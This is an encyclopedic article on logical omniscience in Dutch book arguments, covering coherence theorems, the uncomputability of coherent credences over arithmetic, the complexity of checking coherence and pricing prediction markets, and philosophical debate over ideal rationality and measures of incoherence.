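# Logical omniscience in Dutch book arguments and coherence for bounded reasoners

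## Why the Dutch book argument requires certainty in every logical truth

The Dutch book argument is an argument in the philosophy of probability that a person's degrees of belief ought to obey the mathematical laws of probability. It rests on the fact that anyone whose degrees of belief break those laws will accept, one by one, bets that together lose money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey sketched the argument in "Truth and Probability" in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek ranks it as the most famous defence of the Bayesian thesis that degrees of belief should follow the probability calculus. Nobody is sure where the name comes from. Hájek mentions a story about canny Dutch merchants of the seventeenth century but finds it speculative.

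One law of probability assigns every logical truth a probability of 1. People and computer programs often fail to recognise logical truths because they have limited time, memory and knowledge of logic. Philosophers call such people and programs bounded reasoners. Taken strictly, the Dutch book argument implies that they are all irrational, because it requires logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical truth and never being less confident in a claim than in anything that entails it.

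### Credences as betting prices

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The argument ties that number to action by reading it as a price. Someone with credence 0.7 in rain tomorrow regards 70 cents as the fair price of a bet that pays 1 dollar if it rains and nothing if it does not, and would either buy or sell the bet at that price. This person is the bettor. The opponent, who chooses which bets to make and in which direction, is the bookie. (At a racetrack it is the bookie who posts the odds, so the usual roles are reversed here.)

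The axioms of probability put three conditions on the bettor's credences over a set of sentences:

- Non-negativity: no credence is below 0.
- Normalisation: every tautology has credence 1.
- Finite additivity: if two sentences cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences.

By the Dutch book theorem, a bettor who violates any of these axioms will find acceptable some set of bets that together guarantee her a loss, called a Dutch book. The proof constructs a Dutch book for each axiom, and the one for normalisation matters most here. It concerns tautologies, which are sentences that are true in every row of their truth tables. "It will rain or it will not" is an obvious tautology, but a formula of several lines can be one without looking like it. If a bettor's credence in a tautology T is 0.9, she will sell a bookie, for 90 cents,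 a bet that pays 1 dollar if T is true. Since T is true however the world turns out, she has to pay the dollar and loses 10 cents.

The Dutch book for additivity needs three bets. Suppose a bettor has credence 0.3 in each of two incompatible sentences and 0.5 in their disjunction. She buys a $1 bet on each sentence, for 60 cents in total, and sells a $1 bet on the disjunction for 50 cents. If either of the first two bets wins, she owes the same amount on the third, so she loses 10 cents whatever happens. If her credence in the disjunction were above 0.6, the bookie would guarantee her a loss by reversing every bet. The argument for non-negativity is simpler. A bettor with a negative credence in a sentence would pay someone to take a bet on it, and would lose more if the sentence were true.

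A bookie can also make a Dutch book against a bettor who is more confident in a proposition than in something it entails. Let A be "the serial number on this banknote is a multiple of 9" and B be "the digits of that number add up to a multiple of 3". A entails B by the rules of arithmetic, though many people have never learned the rule. A bettor has credence 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B. The bookie sells her a $1 bet on A for 60 cents and buys a $1 bet on B from her for 50 cents, which leaves her 10 cents down. If A and B are both true, the payouts cancel, and if both are false, neither bet pays, so in either case she loses 10 cents. If B is true and A is false, she owes a dollar and collects nothing, for a total loss of $1.10. She would gain 90 cents if A were true and B false, so she is certain to lose at least 10 cents only because A entails B.

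Her mistake violates the axioms as they stand. A and the negation of B cannot both be true, so additivity gives "A or not B" a credence of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, but no credence may exceed 1. The same reasoning requires equal credences in any two sentences that entail each other. So the requirement applies to every pair of logically connected sentences as well as to tautologies, whether or not anyone has noticed the connection.

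In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem, that a bettor whose prices obey the axioms faces no Dutch book. Hájek points out that the argument would be worthless without it, because if everyone were open to sure losses, obeying the axioms would protect nobody. De Finetti called immunity to a Dutch book "coherence", and the two theorems together show that a bettor is coherent exactly when their prices obey the axioms.

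### Which credences escape a sure loss

Behind all these books stands a more general result, which makes it clear where the demand for logical knowledge enters. Take a finite list of sentences φ₁, …, φₙ. A valuation v assigns each of them 1 (true) or 0 (false). Let V be the set of valuations that count as possible, and let c(φ) be the bettor's credence in φ. The bookie picks a stake s for each sentence, positive if the bettor is to buy the bet and negative if she is to sell it. If v is how things turn out, her total gain is

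s₁(v(φ₁) − c(φ₁)) + … + sₙ(v(φₙ) − c(φₙ)).

A Dutch book relative to a set V of valuations is a choice of stakes that makes the bettor's net payoff negative for every v in V. The bettor avoids every such book exactly when her credences are a weighted average of the valuations in V. This means there are nonnegative weights w(v), summing to 1, for which her credence c(φ) equals the sum of w(v)·v(φ) over V for every sentence φ on the list.

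Paris (2001), in *A note on the Dutch Book method*, gave a general proof and extended it to several non-classical logics. The convex hull of V is the set of all weighted averages of the valuations in V. Bradley (2017), in *Nonclassical Probability and Convex Hulls*, recalls that when V contains the valuations of classical logic, the hull is exactly the set of probability functions. The classical theorem and its converse are therefore both special cases. For infinitely many sentences, *Betting on Quantum Objects* (2017) reports Kühr and Mundici's theorem that the credences must lie in the hull or at a limit of points in it.

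One direction of the proof is short. Suppose the credences are a weighted average of the valuations in V. Under the same weights, each v(φ) averages to c(φ), so every term in the bettor's average total gain vanishes, leaving an average of zero. Numbers that average zero cannot all be negative, so she breaks even or better in at least one possible case.

The proof of the other direction is geometric. A set of credences is a point in a space with one coordinate per sentence. If the point lies outside the convex hull of the valuations, a flat surface can separate it from every valuation. *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018) connects Dutch books to separating surfaces of this kind. The components of a vector at right angles to the surface give the bookie's stakes on each sentence.

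The case of two sentences, A and B, can be drawn as a square with credence in A along the bottom and credence in B up the side. Its corners are the four conceivable valuations: (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (1,0). Since A entails B, the corner (1,0), where A is true and B is false, is excluded. The weighted averages of the other three corners fill the triangle on and above the diagonal, where credence in B is at least as high as credence in A. The bettor with credence 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B is outside this triangle, 0.1 below the diagonal. When the bookie sets stakes of +1 on A and −1 on B, she pays a net price of 0.1 for bets that return v(A) − v(B). That return is never above 0 at the three remaining corners, so she loses at least 0.1.

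If the corner (1,0) is put back, the triangle becomes the whole square and she is coherent. Her credences are the average that gives weight 0.5 to "both true", 0.4 to "both false" and 0.1 to "A true, B false". With the same prices and bets, the bookie can no longer be sure of winning, because there is now a case in which she gains 90 cents. The same happens with a tautology T. If the only admitted valuation makes T true, the hull is the single point 1. If a valuation that makes T false is also admitted, every credence from 0 to 1 is allowed. In general, admitting another valuation never rules out credences that were already permitted.

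A point on the boundary is coherent, but it can still leave a bettor open to a bad set of bets. If A entails B and she has credence 0.5 in both, she may buy a $1 bet on A and sell one on B, each at 50 cents. She can never gain from this, and she loses a dollar if B is true and A is false. *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (2014) uses the term "weak Dutch book" for bets like these, which at best break even and lose in at least one case. She has in effect given the corner (0,1) zero weight, which is perhaps rash but doesn't expose her to a sure loss.

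### How much logic the axioms require

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three versions of the normalisation axiom, which require certainty in tautologies, in logical truths, or in necessary truths. In the general result, each version corresponds to a choice of V, and stronger versions exclude more valuations.

An axiom that requires certainty only in tautologies covers just the truths that truth tables can establish. The sentence "if b has the property F, then something has F" is a logical truth, but a truth table treats "b has F" and "something has F" as unrelated sentences, so it includes a row where the first is true and the second false. A bettor could give the sentence credence 0.9, satisfy the axiom, and still be certain to lose to a bookie who buys a bet on it from her at that price. Requiring certainty in all logical truths prevents this loss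 but not others. "Nothing is both red and green all over" is not a theorem of formal logic, yet it could not be false, so someone who bets against it is also certain to lose.

That seems to extend the argument to certainty in every necessary truth, but doubting a necessary truth can be reasonable. Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are both the planet Venus, and many philosophers hold that a thing could not have failed to be identical with itself. On that view, a bet against "Hesperus is Phosphorus" must lose. But people learned the identity from astronomy, and it was reasonable to doubt it before then. Hájek takes such cases to show that some sure losses involve no irrationality. The same problem arises with contingent facts, because a bettor who is less than certain of one will lose if he bets on it with a bookie who knows it. The usual remedy, which the encyclopedia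 entry describes, is to count a loss as sure only if it does not depend on contingent facts.

Another way to avoid requiring certainty in every logical truth is to count only losses that someone could foresee. A bettor who gives positive credence to a logical falsehood that nobody has yet refuted is then not open to a Dutch book. But this makes coherence depend on what is known, and one has to specify whose knowledge counts. Requiring instead that a mechanical test could detect the loss raises a different problem, because no such test exists for logical truth in general.

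Most of the argument's difficulties with hard logic already arise at the middle strength, which requires certainty in logical truths. This requirement affects more of mathematics than one might expect. The rule about digit sums is not a truth of pure logic, but it follows from the axioms of arithmetic. The value of any particular digit of pi also follows from a finite list of axioms, so the conditional "if these axioms hold, then the digit is such-and-such" is a logical truth and must have credence 1. A bettor who is certain of the axioms must therefore be certain of the digit.

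A sure loss is not enough to show what is wrong with a bettor who is uncertain of some logical truth, since she can decline to bet or may never meet a bookie. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* addresses this by imagining a counterpart who has exactly her credences and cares only about the money in whatever deal is in front of her. If the counterpart accepts a sure loss, the fault must lie in the credences they share. But inferring a fault from a certain loss relies on the idea that it is irrational to enter, knowingly and avoidably, deals that logic guarantees will cost her money. A bettor who has never heard of the rule about digit sums enters such deals without knowing that they guarantee a loss.

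Brian Skyrms, following Ramsey, puts less weight on the monetary loss itself and more on the inconsistency it dramatises, which is that the bettor values the same option differently under two descriptions. This fits a bettor who sees that the descriptions are equivalent and prices them differently anyway. When the bettor does not see the equivalence, Hájek asks whether the failure is a sin of commission (inconsistency) or of omission (a lack of logical omniscience). He suspects that the distinction may not matter in the end if both fall short of an ideal, and he says explicitly that the argument concerns an ideal of rationality suited to logically omniscient agents, not humans. Read that way, the argument assumes logically omniscient agents and works out what else must be true of them, so it does not prove that people ought to be omniscient.

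### The digits of pi

Digits of pi became the standard example of what this leaves out. Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, discussed the proposition that the millionth digit of pi is a 7. By his axioms, its probability must be 1 or 0. Since nobody had calculated the digit, he thought it natural, at least for betting purposes, to put the probability at about 1/10, but he admitted that his theory, like most others, required him to reject that judgment. Good based his axioms on comparisons between degrees of belief rather than on Dutch books, so the difficulty is not specific to Dutch book arguments.

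A bettor might give credence 1/10 to each of the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9". If V contains ten valuations, one for each digit, these credences are their equal-weight average, so by the weighted-average result no bookie can force a loss. But arithmetic rules out nine of the ten valuations. Without them, the hull of V is a single point, with credence 1 in the true digit and 0 in the other nine, and every other assignment is incoherent. A bookie who has worked out the digit can buy a one-dollar bet on it from the bettor for 10 cents and collect the dollar. The bettor loses 90 cents, and strictly speaking that loss was certain from the start.

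If coherence were all that mattered, a bettor who must post prices would do better to pick a digit at random and be certain of it than to spread her credence evenly, because only the guess gives her any chance of being coherent. Yet hardly anyone would call the guesser more rational. The encyclopedia entry makes the same point about any sentence known to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, for which an intermediate credence may be the one that reflects the evidence.

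Good suggested a small change to the axiom that equivalent propositions have equal probabilities. In his version, they have equal probabilities *if you have seen* that they are equivalent. A set of beliefs would then become unreasonable when you found a contradiction in it, but would not have been unreasonable before. He thought the issue mattered in practice because applied mathematicians and chess players often save time by assuming that something is true merely because it is very likely. For example, a mathematician may assume that the nth term of a convergent sequence is close to the limit because the last three terms are close together.

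Leonard Savage, who played a leading part in developing the modern theory of credence (he called it personal probability), raised the problem of computing costs in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). Someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi would need to compute that digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Suppose the prize is 1 dollar for naming the digit correctly. A blind guess is worth 10 cents on average, so computing the digit first adds 90 cents, and anyone who would have to pay more than that for the computation should simply guess. This reasoning is sensible, but it uses a credence of 1/10, which the theory forbids. An agent who meets the theory's standard is already certain of the digit and would gain nothing by computing it, so the theory cannot simply count the cost of thinking as another expense.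 In a reply, Hacking considered the difficulty entirely general, since it concerns logical consequence of every kind. Savage left open whether the theory could make room for the cost of thinking or whether the attempt would end in paradox.

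## Why no algorithm can meet the requirement

A bettor who is unsure of a logical truth may be in any of three situations. In the first, an algorithm would give the answer but requires too much computation, as with Savage's remote digit of pi. In the second, nobody knows an algorithm. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, for example, mathematicians knew of no procedure that would settle it, and a search for counterexamples would have run forever without giving an answer. In the third, no algorithm exists. For example, no program can correctly decide, for every sentence, whether it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, however much time and memory the program has.

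The third situation is the most serious for the Dutch book argument. A bettor who lacks time or money could in principle be given more, but that would not help a bettor who had to be certain of every theorem of arithmetic.

### A program that defies its own price

Let T be a consistent theory that has axioms a program can recognise and is strong enough to describe computations. One example is Peano arithmetic, the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. A sentence is a theorem if T proves it and refutable if T proves its negation. Gödel showed that some sentences are neither theorems nor refutable.

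Suppose that a program computes the bettor's credence in any sentence to any desired accuracy, and that the credence is 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence. The following steps lead to a contradiction.

1. The credences give us a sorting program. For any sentence, it computes the credence to within 1/4 and answers "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. It therefore says "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence. On the sentences that T leaves open it may say either, but it always answers.
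2. Now write a second program, D. A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code, so there is a sentence S of arithmetic that means "D prints 0". D runs the sorting program on S. If the answer is "yes", D prints 1, and if it is "no", D prints 0.
3. Suppose D prints 0. Its run is a finite series of mechanical steps, which T can verify one by one, so S is a theorem. But then the sorting program said "yes", and D printed 1.
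4. Suppose D prints 1. T can verify that too, and so proves that D does not print 0, which makes S refutable. But then the sorting program said "no", and D printed 0.

D must print one of the two outputs but cannot print either, so no program computes such credences. In betting terms, D computes the bettor's price for a bet on what D will print, then prints the output that makes that price wrong. The proof does not use additivity, so even without that requirement, no program can assign certainty to every theorem and to the falsity of every refutable sentence.

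Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, reach the same conclusion, but their argument uses additivity. Anyone with coherent credences over arithmetic could mechanically give every arithmetical sentence a truth value, though not necessarily the correct one. They would go through the sentences in order, each time choosing a value that leaves the combination of choices so far with positive credence. At least one of the two values always does, because the credences of the two continuations add up to the credence of the combination they continue. The result would be a complete and consistent theory containing the axioms, which no program can produce, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

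In pure logic, without arithmetical axioms, a bettor with computable credences can meet the requirement. She might be certain that exactly one thing exists and certain which properties it has. For her, "everything is F" and "something is F" both mean that this one thing is F, so a program can work out the truth value of any first-order sentence. Her credences are all 0 or 1, and they obey every probability axiom. But she gives no credence to arithmetic, which needs infinitely many objects. If a bettor gives some positive credence a to a suitable finite set of arithmetical axioms A, the proof applies again. Her credence in "A and S" is then a whenever A entails S and 0 whenever A refutes S, so a sorting program can tell the two cases apart by comparing that credence with a/2.

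### What escapes the proof

The proof relies on T being able to describe every computation, which weaker theories cannot do. Some weaker theories are decidable, meaning a program can tell which sentences follow from them. Examples are propositional logic and the arithmetic of addition without multiplication. For a decidable theory, a program can go down a list of all sentences and accept each one unless it contradicts the theory together with the sentences already accepted. Assigning credence 1 to the accepted sentences and 0 to the rest is coherent and computable.

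For full arithmetic, a program can do the same thing provisionally. At each stage it searches for contradictions among proofs up to some length, keeps the sentences that have not led to one, and revises its list when a longer search finds one. The credence it gives any particular sentence changes only finitely many times and then settles. Mercier and colleagues use this construction, which goes back to Feferman, to show that a program can approach coherent credences in the limit. Mixing several such lists with fixed weights produces credences between 0 and 1 that evidence can raise or lower.

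They don't consider this much of a practical solution, because the bettor doesn't know at any finite stage how close the current figure is to the final one, or whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results that hold only in the limit, but they usually know something about how fast their estimates converge. Guaranteed lower bounds that rise toward the final credence would help, but no program can produce them for every sentence. If one could, its lower bounds on the credence in "not S" would give upper bounds on the credence in S. The two sets of bounds would converge on the credence and make it computable, which the proof rules out.

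### Decidable cases that are still hard

Propositional logic is decidable, so a program can always determine whether a finite list of credences in propositional sentences is coherent. By the weighted-average result, it has to check whether the credences are a weighted average of rows of the truth table. With 60 atomic sentences, the table has about 10¹⁸ rows, and a computer going through a billion per second would need more than 36 years.

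Computer scientists call this problem probabilistic satisfiability. According to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019), George Boole posed it in the nineteenth century and several others later rediscovered it. *The Complexity of Satisfiability in Non-Iterated and Iterated Probabilistic Logics* (2017) recounts that Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved it NP-complete in 1988 by turning it into a system of linear equations. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves all cases of any of them.

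*Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives a short version of the proof. If credences in k sentences are coherent, they are a weighted average of at most k + 1 rows, so a list of those rows and their weights is a certificate that is quick to check. The problem is therefore in NP. It is also NP-hard, because when every credence is 1, the credences are coherent exactly when all the sentences can be true together, and deciding that is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

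Credences between 0 and 1 can make the problem hard even when the underlying logic is easy. The 1988 result also holds for restricted kinds of sentence for which ordinary satisfiability is easy. *Extending Description Logic EL++ with Linear Constraints on the Probability of Axioms* (2019) gives another example, using a logic for describing classes of things in which a program can decide satisfiability quickly. Setting every credence to 1 only reproduces that easy problem, so the paper encodes hard problems in fractional credences instead, and shows that the logic with probabilities added is NP-complete. Richer constraints on credences can make the problem harder still. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) reports that a more expressive language leads to a problem as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers.

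The bookie faces the same difficulty as the bettor. A list of stakes may be short, but to know that it is a Dutch book, the bookie has to know that the bettor loses money in every row of the truth table. Suppose a bettor has credence 0.9 in a long formula. Buying a bet on the formula from her at that price is a Dutch book if the formula is a tautology and an ordinary gamble if it is not, and a fast general method for recognising tautologies could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Many lists of credences are easy to check, but in the worst cases a bettor may be open to a Dutch book that no bookie could find in a reasonable time.

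### Pricing bets on a horse race

Prediction markets have the same difficulty, with real money at stake. Some use an automated market maker, a program that quotes a price for every bet and trades with anyone at that price, much as the bettor in the Dutch book argument does. At a racetrack, a bet on a horse to win does not directly change the odds on its finishing in the top two, because the track handles the two kinds of bet separately. A combinatorial market is supposed to keep all such prices consistent with one another.

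Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) studied Robin Hanson's pricing rule, the logarithmic market scoring rule, in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*. If traders hold q shares that pay out in a given outcome, the rule gives that outcome the weight exp(q/b), where the constant b sets how fast prices move. The price of a bet is the total weight of the outcomes in which it pays, divided by the total weight of all outcomes, which makes the prices coherent by construction.

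With three horses there are six finishing orders. Before any trading, each order has weight 1, so a share of "A wins" costs 2/6, or about 33 cents. A trader then buys b × ln 2 shares of "A wins", which doubles the weight of the two orders in which A comes first. The total weight rises to 8, and the price of "A wins" rises to 50 cents. The prices of "A comes second" and "A comes last" fall to 25 cents each, although nobody has traded them.

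There are too many outcomes to add up all their weights. Twenty horses can finish in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and a market on how each American state votes has 2⁵⁰ outcomes. Chen and colleagues proved that even if traders may bet only that a particular horse finishes in a particular position, computing the prices is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as *counting* the solutions of any problem in NP. A shortcut is therefore unlikely to exist. In the proof, they choose the numbers of shares so that the prices encode the number of ways to assign horses to positions when only some pairings are allowed. For n horses, n − 1 prices are enough to recover the count, which was already known to be #P-hard to compute. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the hardness result to a wider family of pricing rules.

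In this example, a market maker could easily stay coherent by ignoring all trades and treating every finishing order as equally likely. But it is hard to stay coherent while responding to what traders know in the way that Hanson's rule does.

Finding a book can even be easier than computing these prices. An auctioneer who takes no risk and only matches traders' offers with one another is in effect looking for a book against the traders as a group. Chen and colleagues report that a program can match bets on a horse's position in polynomial time if it is allowed to fill orders in part. For bets of the form "horse A beats horse B", however, matching is NP-hard and pricing is #P-hard.

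*Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) explains that market designers mostly settle for approximations. Chen and colleagues adapted a learning algorithm to price bets on rankings approximately while keeping the market maker's possible loss bounded. Hanson suggested running separate market makers on overlapping groups of events and letting traders make the market makers' prices consistent through arbitrage. With this design, prices are sometimes incoherent, and traders profit from finding the inconsistencies.

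### Coherent priors over the sentences of arithmetic

Since no program can compute coherent credences over arithmetic, several authors have looked for a coherent assignment that a program could approach. They call it a prior because learning from evidence would start from it. In 1964 Haim Gaifman described every coherent assignment as a weighted mixture of complete consistent extensions of the theory, each of which settles every sentence in the language as true or false. This extends averaging over the rows of a truth table to the infinite case.

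Gaifman also introduced the condition that the credence in "every number has F" must be the limit, as n grows, of the credence that the first n numbers all have F. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) wanted a prior under which general laws could be learned from their instances, and this condition makes that possible. By the rules of conditional probability, the credence in a law after n favourable instances is the prior credence in the law divided by the prior credence in those n instances. Under Gaifman's condition the denominator shrinks towards the numerator, so the ratio approaches 1, as long as the law did not start at 0. Hutter and colleagues therefore also asked for positive credence in hypotheses that could be true. Requiring this for every satisfiable sentence contradicts Gaifman's condition, but they proved that priors satisfying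 a weaker version exist.

Mercier and colleagues proved that if a coherent assignment is certain of the Peano axioms and satisfies Gaifman's condition, it gives credence 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. The axioms settle the simplest sentences, those about particular numbers. If some number has a property F, the credence that some number has F is 1, and if none does, the condition makes it 0. The same reasoning extends to more complex sentences one quantifier at a time. Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, but a formula can define anything that a program approaches in the limit. So no program can approach this assignment, even in the limit.

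Gaifman and Marc Snir, who worked with such assignments in 1982, knew of the difficulty. They proposed calling a prior definable if its values on simple empirical sentences are definable, since those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that these sentences contain no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers, so the proposal leaves out what the richer language was meant to provide. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues report in *Logical Induction* (2016) that Sawin and Demski showed that the prior Hutter's group proposed in 2013 has no computable approximation. Gaifman's condition is probably the obstacle there too.

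A program can approach Abram Demski's 2012 prior. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes a variant, which generates a program by coin tosses and reads its output as a list of sentences. It accepts the list if it is consistent with the axioms and everything accepted so far, discards it otherwise, and repeats this forever. With probability 1 this builds a complete consistent theory, and the credence in a sentence is the chance that it ends up in that theory. If a 40-bit program prints just one sentence, and the axioms do not refute it, the sentence has credence at least 2⁻⁴⁰, since the coins might produce that program first.

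No program can test consistency perfectly, but a program can approximate the test in stages. At stage n, it runs each random program for 2ⁿ steps and searches proofs of length up to 2ⁿ for contradictions. As n grows, the resulting credences converge to the prior.

This prior violates Gaifman's condition. If the Peano axioms are consistent, they cannot refute the sentence "some number encodes a proof of a contradiction from the Peano axioms", so the prior gives it a small positive credence. But they do refute the claim for each particular number, so the prior gives every instance credence 0.

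Convergence is also a weak guarantee. A program that converges to a coherent prior may assign any credence to a claim about a digit of pi until it computes that digit. *Inductive Coherence* therefore sets a stronger standard. Suppose a fast program lists pairs of equivalent sentences whose proofs of equivalence quickly grow too long to find. A reasoner who meets the standard must, from some stage onwards, give the two sentences in each pair nearly equal credences without waiting for the proofs. The variant of Demski's prior, approximated as above, meets this standard. But Garrabrant and colleagues had no reason to expect that it would give credence 1/10 to the claim that a very remote digit of pi is a 7. *Logical Induction*, which appeared later the same year, achieved that result by a different method, based on traders limited to polynomial-time strategies.

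## The view that omniscience is the right standard, with shortfalls measured by degree

Many defenders of the Dutch book argument accept the impossibility results, which show that no person or program can be certain of every theorem, but still treat that certainty as the right standard. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* describes this as a very popular view among Bayesians, who hold that logical omniscience is a correct requirement on an *ideally* rational person. On this view, a bettor who gives credence 1/10 to each possible value of a remote digit of pi falls short of the ideal, as everyone does, and the remaining task is to measure how far short.

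### An ideal that nobody reaches

Most people already accept a standard of this kind for full beliefs, which do not come in degrees. They think such beliefs should be consistent, meaning that they could all be true together. Testing a large set of beliefs for consistency can be as impractical as testing credences for coherence, yet hardly anyone concludes that a hidden contradiction is harmless. Gottlob Frege published the first volume of his system for deriving arithmetic from logic in 1893, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it led to a contradiction. Frege was a very careful logician, and it would be odd to blame him for missing it. But his beliefs were inconsistent throughout those nine years, and the discovery dismayed him because it revealed a fault that was already there.

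Consistency is also the special case of coherence in which every credence is 1. So anyone who treats consistency as an ideal for full belief, even though it is unattainable, needs a separate reason not to treat coherence as an ideal for credences below 1.

Christensen's *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* (2007) restates a general defence of ideal standards of rationality from his 2004 book. When we call people more or less rational, he argues, we are judging how well they do along certain dimensions, such as freedom from wishful thinking and the ability to judge people's characters without bigotry. Perfection along these dimensions may be beyond any human being, but we still know which direction is better. Respect for logic looks like another such dimension. We can understand what it involves by describing an imaginary thinker who has the quality completely, and coherence is part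 of that description. Christensen compares this with the efficiency of cars. No car can be perfectly efficient, but other things being equal, a car is better the closer it comes. He also sees no reason to assume that the upper limit of rationality matches the limit of human abilities.

The defence depends on distinguishing between evaluating someone's beliefs and blaming the person for them. "Ought" is often said to imply "can", and if this is true of rationality, then rationality cannot require anyone to be omniscient. Christensen replies that our ordinary notion of rationality does not work this way, since we can call someone with paranoid schizophrenia irrational without implying that he is able to do better.

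A simpler case makes it harder to accept that someone can reason well and still have a defective credence. In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) imagines a first-year logic student who has just learned to use truth tables and has to determine the status of Peirce's law, (((p → q) → p) → p), which is a tautology. The student starts out unsure and becomes more confident as each of the four rows comes out true. Pettigrew thinks the student is clearly not irrational at any stage. A defender of the ideal can agree that the student is reasoning well but still hold that the initial credence was defective.

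Declan Smithies draws that line in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (2015) by distinguishing two standards of rationality. Ordinary standards allow for human limitations, and the student meets them. Ideal standards make no such allowance, so anyone ignorant of any logical truth falls short of them. Smithies means this as a true claim about how people ought to reason. He contrasts it with idealisations in science, such as ecological models that treat the number of animals in a population as continuous. Ecologists know the number is discrete but ignore the error because it does little harm. On a rival reading of probability theory, logical omniscience is likewise a harmless falsehood that makes the mathematics convenient.

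Pettigrew rejects the requirement for people like the student but keeps it for agents with no limits on computation, processing or storage. He and Smithies therefore agree about what an unlimited mind would believe, but disagree about whether a limited mind makes a mistake by believing something else.

The philosopher Richard Foley objected that if knowing all of logic is an ideal that people approximate, so is knowing every empirical fact. But nobody thinks a person is less than ideally rational for having no idea how many fish are in a lake. Foley saw no ground for treating the two kinds of ignorance differently.

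Smithies answers with a thought experiment about a demon like Descartes's. If the demon gives a victim a lifetime of false sensory experiences, she will be wrong about nearly everything around her, but she may still respond to her experiences perfectly rationally. Now suppose the demon makes it seem to her that contradictions are true, or that "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet" together prove that it rained. If she believes these things because they seem true, it is much less natural to call her fully rational. Smithies thinks the same is true of a victim who merely suspends judgment about whether contradictions are false.

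This reveals a difference between logic and empirical fact, but only for elementary logic. If the demon hid only the millionth digit of pi, the victim would seem as rational as before. Smithies admits that intuitions about the demon can be resisted, but he supports them with a theory. He holds that a logical truth is itself a source of conclusive justification for believing it, and that working through a proof only enables a person to use the justification she already had. On this theory, even people who have never calculated the digit of pi have conclusive justification for believing the right answer. Anyone who thinks that a person must be able to access her justification will reject the theory for this reason.

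### Why an ideal needs a measure

The ideal is useless as advice to a bettor who has to price bets on a remote digit of pi, because it requires her to be certain of the right digit without helping her find it. Christensen doesn't see this as a problem. He doubts that philosophers are especially good at improving other people's thinking, and he sees no reason why the theory of rational belief should consist only of advice on how to think better.

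Even as a means of evaluation, though, the bare ideal is too coarse. The student who doubts Peirce's law and a gambler who is 90 per cent confident of each horse in a three-horse race both count as incoherent, and the ideal does not distinguish between them. If everyone is incoherent, we learn very little about a person from the fact that they are.

The standard remedy is to rank incoherent states by how incoherent they are. Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, argues that an unattainable ideal can still matter if we can sensibly say which approximations to it are better. He develops a theory of belief that allows for incoherence and provides such a ranking. His example is a machinist making a cylindrical part. No lathe can produce a perfect cylinder, but a drawing of one still lets the machinist compare how close parts come to it and gives the factory a reason to buy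 a better lathe.

In the analogy, we can measure how far a part departs from a cylinder, and rounder parts work better in the machine. The defender of coherence has to establish the corresponding claims about coherence.

### Rates of loss, profit and incoherence

In *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane of Carnegie Mellon University apply their measures of incoherence to mathematics. They concede that a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in a mathematical statement is incoherent, a result Savage found troubling in the case of the digits of pi. They keep the definition of coherence that gives this result and ask how badly the bettor can be made to lose.

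The size of the sure loss cannot be the answer, because a bookie can double it by doubling every stake. One has to divide it by some measure of how much money is involved. In a bet that pays 1 dollar, bought for 60 cents, the buyer puts 60 cents at risk and the seller puts 40 cents at risk. That gives three natural divisors:

- The *rate of loss* is the sure loss divided by the total that the bettor puts at risk.
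- The *rate of profit* is the same sum divided by the total that the bookie puts at risk.
- The *neutral rate* is the same sum divided by the two totals added together.

In each case the bettor's degree of incoherence is the highest rate that any bookie could achieve against her prices. A coherent bettor scores 0 on all three.

Their example has three states, exactly one of which must obtain. The bettor prices a 1-dollar bet on each at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1. These prices should add up to 1 but add up to 1.5. If a bookie sells her all three bets, she pays $1.50, collects $1 whichever state obtains, and loses 50 cents. She risks the $1.50 she paid, and the bookie also risks $1.50 (40, 20 and 90 cents on the three bets).

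The bookie could also leave out the third bet. The bettor then pays $1.40 and collects at most $1, so she is sure to lose at least 40 cents. She stakes $1.40, but the bookie stakes only 60 cents.

| Bets sold to the bettor | Sure loss | Rate of loss | Rate of profit | Neutral rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three states | $0.50 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| First two states only | $0.40 | 2/7 | 2/3 | 1/5 |

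A bookie who wants to take the largest share of the bettor's money should sell all three bets. One who wants the best return on capital, or who goes by the neutral rate, should sell only two. The measures differ because the bettor pays only 10 cents for the third bet and her sure loss rises by the full 10 cents, while the bookie has to tie up 90 cents to gain that amount.

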